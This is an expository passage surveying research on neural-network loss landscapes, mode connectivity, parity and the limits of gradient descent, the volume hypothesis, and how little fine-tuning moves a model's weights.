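The paper tested the condition on two common image networks, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet. The test checked, at the start of each epoch, whether the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the weights where the run ended. It did, except during an early period for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and the same was true at random points near the path. VGG networks did not show this pattern.

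The slopes along a run would be expected to point towards its final weights, because that is where the run went. To control for this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a smaller version of each network for ten epochs, then continued from there 50 times with different random seeds. The 50 final solutions were far apart, yet the slopes along every run almost always pointed partly towards all of them. The exceptions were two in 343,000 checks for the ResNet and 0.1% of checks for the DenseNet. The runs seem to have gone down one broad slope that leads towards many solutions, so they may not have needed to cross any ridge between solutions.

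### Do real networks meet barriers?

The worry about poor local minima comes largely from pictures with one or two dimensions. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each of N curvatures were independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all are positive would be about 1 in 1,000 for N = 10 and 1 in 10³⁰ for N = 100. Almost every point with zero gradient would be a saddle, where the loss decreases in at least one direction.

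In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) base a more careful version of this argument on results from statistical physics. In certain random landscapes with many dimensions, level points with high loss are almost always saddles, and nearly all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. They searched for level points in small networks trained on shrunken images and found that, as in those landscapes, points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved downwards.

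A saddle can still delay training for a long time. If the loss has curvature −0.01 along one direction and η is 0.1, the distance from the saddle along that direction grows by only 0.1% per step. That distance takes about 6,900 steps to grow a thousandfold, and during that time the run looks stuck in a minimum.

However, real losses are not random functions, and small networks do have bad minima. Mohtashami and colleagues cite Safran and Shamir, who found that gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks often gets stuck in poor minima unless the network has more neurons than the task requires.

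Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, looked for obstacles by calculating the loss along a straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. For most of their seven models, the loss fell smoothly all the way. A convolutional network had one low barrier near the start. A generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but SGD had gone around it.

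If the loss falls steadily along the line, a downhill route exists, though training need not have followed it. Later work that Mohtashami and colleagues cite found that the loss doesn't fall steadily along this line when the learning rate is large. A downhill route could exist off the line, so this finding doesn't prove that those runs had to cross a barrier.

### Curved paths between solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues also drew straight lines between pairs of trained networks and found high loss in the middle. This doesn't show that the networks are in separate basins, because a curved path between them could still have low loss. In the two-weight model, for example, the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give the right output of 1. Halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the output is 1.56 and the loss is 0.16, but the curve ab = 1 connects the same two points with zero loss throughout.

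The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are separate in this model because any path between them crosses a = 0, where the loss is 0.5. Adding a second neuron, so that the output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, removes this barrier. We can gradually increase the second neuron's contribution until a₁ and b₁ are zero, then reduce it again as a₁ and b₁ become negative, keeping the output at 1 throughout. Extra neurons make it possible to rebuild one part of a network while another part produces the output.

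Two groups looked for such paths in real networks in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts and joined each pair by two straight segments that meet at a bend. To position the bend, they repeatedly picked a random point on the path, calculated the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce that loss. One bend was enough to keep the loss and the test error almost constant along the path. On the direct line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

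The path between two networks wasn't unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart, compared with a distance of 50 between the networks' weights. Networks along a path also made usefully different predictions, so the path didn't just connect rescaled copies of one network. A follow-up by Gotmare and colleagues found similar paths between networks trained with different learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and optimizers.

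Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks between two solutions and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it couldn't slide to one end. On ResNets and DenseNets, the loss stayed nearly flat along the resulting paths, and test error rose only slightly. They conclude that the solutions are probably parts of one connected region. They also cite a study in which high barriers in a network with three hidden neurons disappeared as neurons were added. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) mentions a theorem by Nguyen that, under mild assumptions, all points below any given loss form one connected region.

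These large image networks therefore have one basin if we allow curved paths between solutions, and many if we allow only straight lines. The curved paths weaken the claim that ridges keep training away from good solutions. But they are little help in predicting where a run will go, because Garipov and Draxler needed both solutions before they could find a path between them, and a run that has reached one solution has no slope to follow along a flat path to another.

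### When does a run commit?

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how early in training the outcome is settled. They trained a network for k steps and made two copies. Each copy finished training with its own random order of examples and random changes to the images, such as crops and flips. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two trained copies, and defined the barrier as the highest error minus the average error of the two copies. They called the network stable at step k if the barrier, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order, was below 2%.

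With k = 0, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. For all the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from the same weights. As k increased, this barrier shrank and then disappeared.

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
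| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tested.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every pair of copies for a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule reset. The barriers were the same as before.

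The experiment also suggests that noise at a high learning rate does not often carry runs across barriers in practice. The standard ResNet-20 kept its initial learning rate of 0.1 until step 32,000, so pairs of copies made at step 2,000 trained for 30,000 steps at the full rate on different batches. They ended with no barrier on the line between them. If noise often moved runs into other basins at that rate, many pairs should have ended in different basins. The test would not detect both copies moving to the same new region, but different random noise is unlikely to have moved them to the same place.

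Early in training, however, before step 2,000, the order of the examples is enough to determine which region the network ends up in, as judged by the straight-line test. The runs probably diverge at this stage without having to cross a barrier of higher loss.

### A bad start that plain SGD barely leaves

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, gave networks a bad starting point by first training them on images with random labels, which forces a network to memorise. They then trained the networks on the correct labels. With plain SGD, most of the networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was much lower than after a normal start. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

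| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmented images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmented images and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Liu and colleagues also measured displacement as a fraction of the final weights' length. With plain SGD, it was about 0.9 from a random start but only about 0.2 when the network had first been trained on random labels. The network that had memorised random labels was already close to weights that fit the correct ones, so training moved it a short distance and stopped. Training would stop there even without a ridge blocking the way to a better solution, because the slope is almost zero once the training loss is.

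Augmentation and weight decay change the loss so that the bad solution is no longer a minimum. With both of these and momentum, the ResNet-18 had a relative displacement of 12.4, meaning that the displacement was 12.4 times the final length of the weights. Much of this movement was shrinkage, because the weights must have been at least 11 times as long at the start as at the end to produce a ratio that large.

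Momentum doesn't change the loss function, yet adding it alone raised test accuracy from 56% to 89%. Momentum can make steps up to ten times as long, so the improvement may be an effect of the learning rate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary learning-rate schedules throughout, but say that a very large rate for a few steps might also get plain SGD out of a bad start.

### The debate about path dependence

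Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* turns the question of how much a training run's history matters into several predictions. A circuit here is a part of a network that carries out a particular task.

| Question | If path dependence is high | If path dependence is low |
|---|---|---|
| Do similar runs produce similar models? | No, small differences in training change how the model generalises | Yes |
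| Does a half-trained model resemble the final one? | Yes, in its high-level properties | Often not, because they can change late |
| Do early circuits survive? | Yes, and later learning builds on them | No, better circuits often replace them |
| Does the order of learning matter? | Yes | No |

High and low path dependence each have advantages for AI safety. If path dependence is high, developers can check a model early in training, while it is still simple enough to understand, and the results and any corrections are more likely to last. But a second laboratory that copies a safe training method with slight changes may get an unsafe model. If path dependence is low, a method that works once should work again, but a change late in training could undo what an early check confirmed.

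Commenters on the post offered evidence for and against path dependence. One pointed to *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, where pretraining sometimes left a model less able to adapt to new data. Another pointed to induction heads, circuits that continue patterns seen earlier in a text. They form suddenly, and at around the same point in training across many sizes of language model. A third expected path dependence to vary between training methods, which would let developers choose how much of it they want. This commenter added that low path dependence is hard to prove, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input.

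Frankle and colleagues' results support high path dependence for the location of the final weights. A network's weights a few thousand steps into training are a good guide to where it will end up, while another run is a poor guide. For average accuracy, the results are closer to low path dependence, because each network's accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point across different starting weights. The safety argument is about behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

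Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared both the location and behaviour of many fine-tuned copies of BERT, a 2018 language model. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the last layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. Other sentences were designed to detect models that only compare words, which would wrongly classify "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Some models did well on these sentences and others failed.

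The models fell into two groups. There was little or no barrier on the straight line between two models from the same group, but the loss rose between models from different groups. One group relied on shared words and ignored their order, while the other took account of sentence structure. Group membership predicted performance on the trick sentences much better than sharpness did. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups on two other tasks.

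They also followed models during fine-tuning. Some near the boundary moved towards the larger group, but those well inside a group became more firmly part of it. This is close to what Hebbar and Hubinger describe as high path dependence, where models form distinct clusters, each model's cluster is settled early, and the final model can be predicted from a half-trained one.

The barriers may matter less than they seem to. Grouping the models simply by the distance between their weights gave similar results, and a curved path of low loss might still connect the groups. But the models deep inside a group stayed there whether or not such a path existed, and an early check would have identified the ones that later relied on shared words.

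## Are there good solutions that gradient descent cannot find?

A run that could cross every barrier in the landscape would still fail if the slope didn't show which way to go. This limit would follow from the information claim alone (that each update uses only the slope at the current point), so it would apply at any learning rate. The standard example is a puzzle called parity.

### Parity

A network is trained on random n-bit strings labelled with their parity, and has to predict the parity of new strings. A string's parity is odd if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1, and even otherwise. The secret positions are the same for every string. If they are 2, 3 and 5, the string 01101 has odd parity, because all three of those bits are 1. Changing any one of them changes the parity, and changing any other bit has no effect.

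In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons on this task. About 1.5n neurons are enough to represent any parity, so a perfect solution always existed. But learning became harder as n grew, and at about n = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

To explain this, they hold the weights fixed and ask how much the gradient depends on which positions are secret. Let h(x) be the right answer for the string x, with 1 for even and −1 for odd, and let p(x) be the network's output. If the loss is ½(p − h)² averaged over all strings, its slope along weight j is

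average of p·∂p/∂wⱼ − average of h·∂p/∂wⱼ

Only the second average depends on the secret positions. It measures how well the right answers correlate with the output's response to a change in weight j.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. If we treat each parity as a list of 2ⁿ answers, the lists are at right angles to one another. The squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length, so the output's response to weight j can correlate strongly with only a few parities. Adding up over all the weights and dividing by the number of parities gives

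variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient. The variance here is over the choice of secret positions, and the bound holds for every architecture and at every point in weight space. For 50 bits, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret positions typically has a length of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ G.

### Why a larger learning rate doesn't help

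SGD has to detect this tiny signal against the noise from random batches. While the outputs are near zero, the gradient for a single example has a length of about G, so a batch of 1,000 examples has a random error of about 0.03G. The learning rate multiplies both parts of the step:

| Learning rate η | Informative part of the step | Random part of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ G | 0.0003G |
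| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ G | 0.03G |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ G | 3G |

At every learning rate, the noise is about a million times as large as the signal. The movement from the signal is steady and the movement from the noise is random, so the signal would eventually overtake the noise, but only after about a trillion steps. Rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can also change a number by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size, so even an average over every possible string could lose the signal.

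A large step also moves the weights elsewhere, but the same bound applies there. At any point, the gradient is informative about at most a tiny fraction of the parities, so a run could reach a useful point only by luck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the failure doesn't seem to come from bad local minima or saddle points.

### What the argument rules out

The training data contain enough information to find the secret positions. Each string and its parity give one equation for those positions, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, can usually solve a 50-bit parity from slightly more than 50 examples. Gradient descent loses this information when it averages over examples.

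Computer scientists study this loss using statistical queries. A statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual examples and can request only averages over the data, each with a small error. A gradient is a list of such averages. Parities are known to be hard to learn for every statistical-query algorithm, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

The variance bound alone doesn't prove that SGD must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if its gradients are precise enough for the batch size. But Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues note in *The staircase property* (2021) that such results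 rely on highly irregular networks, with different parts built to carry out different steps of the imitated algorithm. The limit probably does hold for ordinary networks with random starting weights.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

If only a few positions are secret, there are far fewer possible sets. With 3 secret positions out of 50, there are 19,600, so the bound allows an informative part as large as G/140. With batches of 1,000, that part could stand out from the noise after about 20 steps.

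*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 kinds of network on strings of n bits with k secret positions, where n ranged from 10 to 30 and k from 2 to 4. In every combination of settings, at least one of four learning rates led to a perfect solution in at least 20% of runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the known limit for statistical queries, on the order of nᵏ. For most of a typical run, the error stayed at the level of guessing, then suddenly fell.

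Training does not seem to have been a random search, even though the curve stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. A random search would sometimes find a solution at the start, and none of a million runs did. The time to a solution also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on the random batches.

Barak and colleagues show how the gradient can reveal the secret positions before the network predicts anything useful. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that parity is the product of the k secret bits. Consider one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1 and a loss that rewards agreement with the right answer. Apart from its sign, the slope along weight i is the average of h(x)·xᵢ, counting only the strings whose bits have a positive sum. If i is a secret position, xᵢ cancels and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, h(x)·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. Products of fewer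 bits correlate more strongly with whether the sum is positive, so the secret positions have steeper slopes. For 51 bits, the sizes are:

| Secret positions k | Slope at a secret position | Slope elsewhere | Examples needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | Hundreds |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | About a million |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | Hundreds of millions |

A single neuron of this kind can't compute the parity, but a network can amplify the difference in slopes until its neurons depend mainly on the secret bits. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss stayed flat. They also prove that gradient flow on a simplified network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all the time before it succeeds. Training can therefore succeed without jumps or noise, even when the loss alone makes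 it look stuck.

Their proof for standard ReLU networks requires special starting weights and very large batches, but the experiments also worked with small batches. On longer strings, the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend.

### Staircases

Easier patterns in the same data can lead training to a hard one. Abbe and colleagues compared two targets on strings of 30 bits, again written as 1 and −1. One was the product of the first ten bits. The other was the staircase function

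x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

whose last term is that same product. They trained the same five-layer network with the same settings on each target. It learned the whole staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the product alone.

The network learned the terms of the staircase in order. The slope for x₁ is easy to detect, and once the network has a neuron that responds to x₁, it only needs to combine that neuron with one more bit to learn the next term. If each step means choosing one new bit, there are 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates, compared with about 30 million possible sets for a direct search for the ten-bit product.

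Abbe and colleagues prove that a network can learn functions of this kind in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Their proof is for a specially designed network trained one layer at a time, so it supports the explanation but doesn't cover ordinary training. Later work measures a function's difficulty by its leap complexity. According to *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), this is the smallest number k for which the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most k new bits. It is 1 for the staircase and 10 for the lone product.

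### Teaching the steps

If the data contain no staircase, a teacher can add one. Suppose 25 of 50 positions are secret, which leaves about 10¹⁴ possible sets of secret positions. The teacher could give the parity of the first two secret bits, then the parity of that result and the third secret bit, and so on. Each of the 24 steps is the parity of two values, drawn from the input bits and the earlier results, so the learner has at most about 2,600 pairs to consider at each step.

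Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures. Each example contained several images of a sloping line, and the network had to say whether an odd or even number of lines sloped downwards. When networks were trained only on the final answer, they made no visible progress once each example contained enough images. Networks that were also trained on the direction of each line did much better after 2,500 steps than the others did after 20,000.

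The same idea explains part of the benefit of chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. For parities of half the bits, *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that the number of updates needed grows polynomially with n if training includes the intermediate steps and exponentially if it doesn't. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn such parities in a single update if it receives the correct earlier steps at each stage.

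A model that learns a task by writing out the steps doesn't always need to keep writing them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity with written steps, then learn to give the answer directly as training gradually removes them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a deeper model. Gradient descent can therefore reach a direct solution this way, even though training on the final answer alone would not find it.

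*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found that small transformers trained only on the final answer got the parity right for 66% of 8-bit strings and 50% of longer ones. Models that also had intermediate results as training targets solved parity in 15 of 18 runs without writing out any steps.

### Would a random solution do as well?

Gradient descent can't find any good solution for parity. On ordinary data it usually finds one, but a large network also has many bad solutions that fit the training data perfectly. If gradient descent is what selects the good ones, picking one of the solutions that fit at random should do much worse.

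In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with a network that learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. About 10³⁰ labellings are possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs. They also estimated how random networks that fit the training data would label the test images, and the same labellings dominated. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random networks.

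The figure of 10³⁰ makes the agreement seem more surprising than it is. Some images were much harder than others, and two accurate methods that struggle with the same images will often produce the same labellings. Mingard and colleagues also had to approximate random sampling with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They did find smaller differences between training methods. For example, changing the batch size altered the probabilities of different labellings, and changing the learning rate could offset this.

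In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled finite networks directly. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. When compared at the same normalised loss, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up much more of weight space than bad ones.

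Guessing weights at random works only on tiny problems. If a random network labelled each image by a coin flip, it would fit 32 images about once in four billion tries, and 600 images about once in 10¹⁸⁰ tries. Chiang and colleagues therefore used two classes and at most 32 training images for these tests.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that starting weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs very large. The gradient then almost vanishes as soon as the training images are classified correctly, and SGD stops improving. With these weights and 16 training images, they reproduced the original result of about 83% test accuracy for both SGD and guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed at about 83%. Wider networks improved SGD but not guessing.

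### More data, wider networks

Later studies reached both conclusions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, estimated the volume of good and bad solutions on four tasks. They found that typical networks that fit the training data matched or beat those trained with SGD, though the advantage was smaller in wider networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. They used a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, so they could estimate how common even very rare networks are. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network.

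| Data | Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient-based training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the data grow. This fits the close match Mingard found with 10,000 images. But gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%, and the trend in error rates is less clear. On MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The weights in these networks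 could take only two values, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a simple matrix from a few measurements. It proves that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until it predicts new measurements no better than it would without training data, whereas gradient descent is known to do well. Guessing improves as the network gets deeper, and eventually becomes perfect.

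*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks. If a small network can explain the data, a large network chosen at random from those that fit the data will probably do well on new data, because the small network can be embedded in the large one in a huge number of ways. The bound on the error is roughly the product of the widths and depths of both networks, divided by the number of examples. It gets weaker as the large network gets wider, so it doesn't guarantee low error for very wide networks with little data.

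### Gradients, data or architecture?

Madhow and Wang's theorem also applies to parity, since a small network can represent it. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits, so a typical random network that fits enough examples of a 50-bit parity would also predict new ones. Finding such a network by guessing would take impractically many tries, but since one exists, the data and architecture are sufficient. Gradient descent fails because of the averaged gradient, and data with easier steps can remove this obstacle.

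Other failures do depend on the architecture. The variance argument doesn't apply to the parity of all the bits, because there are no secret positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time, can learn this task. It is hard for transformers to learn, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Hahn and Rofin showing that a transformer's loss landscape is very steep for this task.

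Multiplication is a disputed case. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that transformers trained only on the answers learned the first and last digits but got stuck on most of the middle ones. A larger model got stuck in the same way, but an extra training target solved the problem. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers as a single line of symbols. When the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

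In image classifiers, the architecture makes many of the solutions that fit the training data reasonably good, and gradient descent usually finds better ones than random sampling does, at least when data are scarce. These sampling experiments were all far smaller in scale than a language model. Barak and colleagues do not settle how often real tasks, such as writing programs, contain parity-like problems, so nobody knows how much this limit on gradient descent matters in practice.

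## How far does fine-tuning move a trained model, and does that limit what it can learn?

Pretraining usually moves a model's weights far, but fine-tuning can more than triple accuracy on a task while moving them by less than a thousandth of the weight vector's length.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers from sources such as human experts or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and training favours those with high rewards. GRPO, a common RL method for language models, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gradient steps make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

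Even a tiny amount of fine-tuning measurably changes a model's output probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, fine-tuned five language models and compared these probabilities before and after. Using only the one-letter prompt "x", they could detect a single training step on one unrelated conversation.

### Similar accuracy at very different distances

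*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. Hoy, Wang and Pan started from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. At each step, the evolution strategy makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to all of each copy's weights and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that raised the reward and away from the noise that lowered it.

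| Task | Accuracy before | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Training on Countdown moved the weights a distance of 1.00 with GRPO and 87.28 with the evolution strategy. If a typical weight has size 0.02, these distances are about 0.08% and 7% of the length of the weight vector. The two displacements were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy at three points on the straight line between the two models and found no barrier, though three points could miss a narrow one.

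The larger distance is almost entirely a random walk. If a weight has no effect on the reward, its change at each step is the average of N random numbers multiplied by the learning rate α, which has a typical size of α/√N. Over T steps and d such weights, the changes add up to a displacement of about

α√(Td/N)

With α = 0.00075, N = 30, d = 4 billion and T = 100, the formula gives 86.6. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, it gives 173.2, and the measured displacement was 173.00. The formula does not depend on the task, so a run with meaningless rewards would have travelled about as far.

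Gradient descent without noise doesn't move in directions where the loss is flat, because the slope there is zero. Hoy and colleagues treat GRPO as an approximation of noise-free gradient descent. On their account, the line between the two models has no loss barrier because it runs mostly along flat directions, and the two displacements are nearly at right angles because one of them is mostly noise.

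Noise explains only part of the difference in direction. If the evolution strategy had made GRPO's whole change and added noise to it, the cosine similarity would have been about 1/87, or 0.01. The measured value is a hundred times smaller. The two methods therefore seem to have improved the model through mostly different changes, which suggests that a model can learn the same task through many different small changes.

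Distance in flat directions is also a poor measure of how much a model's answers change. We can measure that change with the KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. On Countdown, it was 0.21 for the evolution strategy and 0.38 for GRPO, even though the evolution strategy moved the model 87 times as far.

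Directions that are flat for one task may still matter for others. After training on all four tasks, the evolution strategy lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. The evolution strategy did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. They found that it had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over almost all the matrices, and the updates had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

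Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and no weight differed by more than 0.0001 between the two versions. They suggest that RL changes few weights because the model learns from text it was already likely to write. Their finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers changed only about 9% of the weights supports this.

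Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. RL often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and a typical Adam step changes a weight by no more than that. A weight near 0.02 therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next value and round to it.

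*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Training also kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, where changes that did not show up in the bfloat16 values could build up. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the sparsity disappeared when the model was trained entirely in 32-bit format, and that the model performed equally well.

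Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also object to how Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes. The earlier count ignored any difference below 0.00001, but small weights can change by less than that even in bfloat16. Using a test that adjusts for the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed 8% to 64% of the weights. SFT still changed more, from 81% to over 99%.

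They argue that rounding exaggerates a real pattern. Since small changes build up in the 32-bit copy, a weight that stays the same over thousands of steps must have received very small updates or updates that cancelled out. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, also changed similar sets of weights. In one layer, of the weights that at least one of two runs changed, both runs changed about 58%, compared with 43% expected by chance.

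To test whether the pretrained model causes this pattern, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of some layers without changing what the network computes. The overlap in those layers fell to chance level. But a rotation also changes which weights are small, and small weights change most easily in bfloat16, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the model's structure from that of rounding.

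### A displacement of 0.003%

A model's behaviour can change noticeably with an even smaller displacement. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, on a stronger model's successful programming sessions. They trained it to match the stronger model's actions, such as commands and submissions, but not its reasoning. In the version they released in November 2026, the adapted matrices had moved by 0.003% of their length, and more than 97% of their weights were unchanged.

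The released model scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Sandha and colleagues measured 63.3% for the original model, so the like-for-like gain is 5.8 points. NVIDIA reports a lower score for the original, 60.7%. The new model wrote about as much reasoning per step as the original and submitted fewer wrong answers as finished work. Its scores on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and vision changed by at most 1.2 points.

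The update was so small that rounding the result to bfloat16 removed about two thirds of the update's length. What remained pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 to the original update. Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the weights at every training step, so that the loss reflected the model they would release.

They also trained another model on the same data but rounded it only at the end. It moved by 0.003% too, but scored 63.5%, practically the same as the original model. The distance a model moved therefore didn't show whether it had improved. Some of the gap between the two runs may come from selection, because they chose the first run's checkpoint from four candidates using part of Terminal-Bench and evaluated the second run at the same step.

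### Full and low-rank updates

Sandha and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, A and B contain 262,144 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W.

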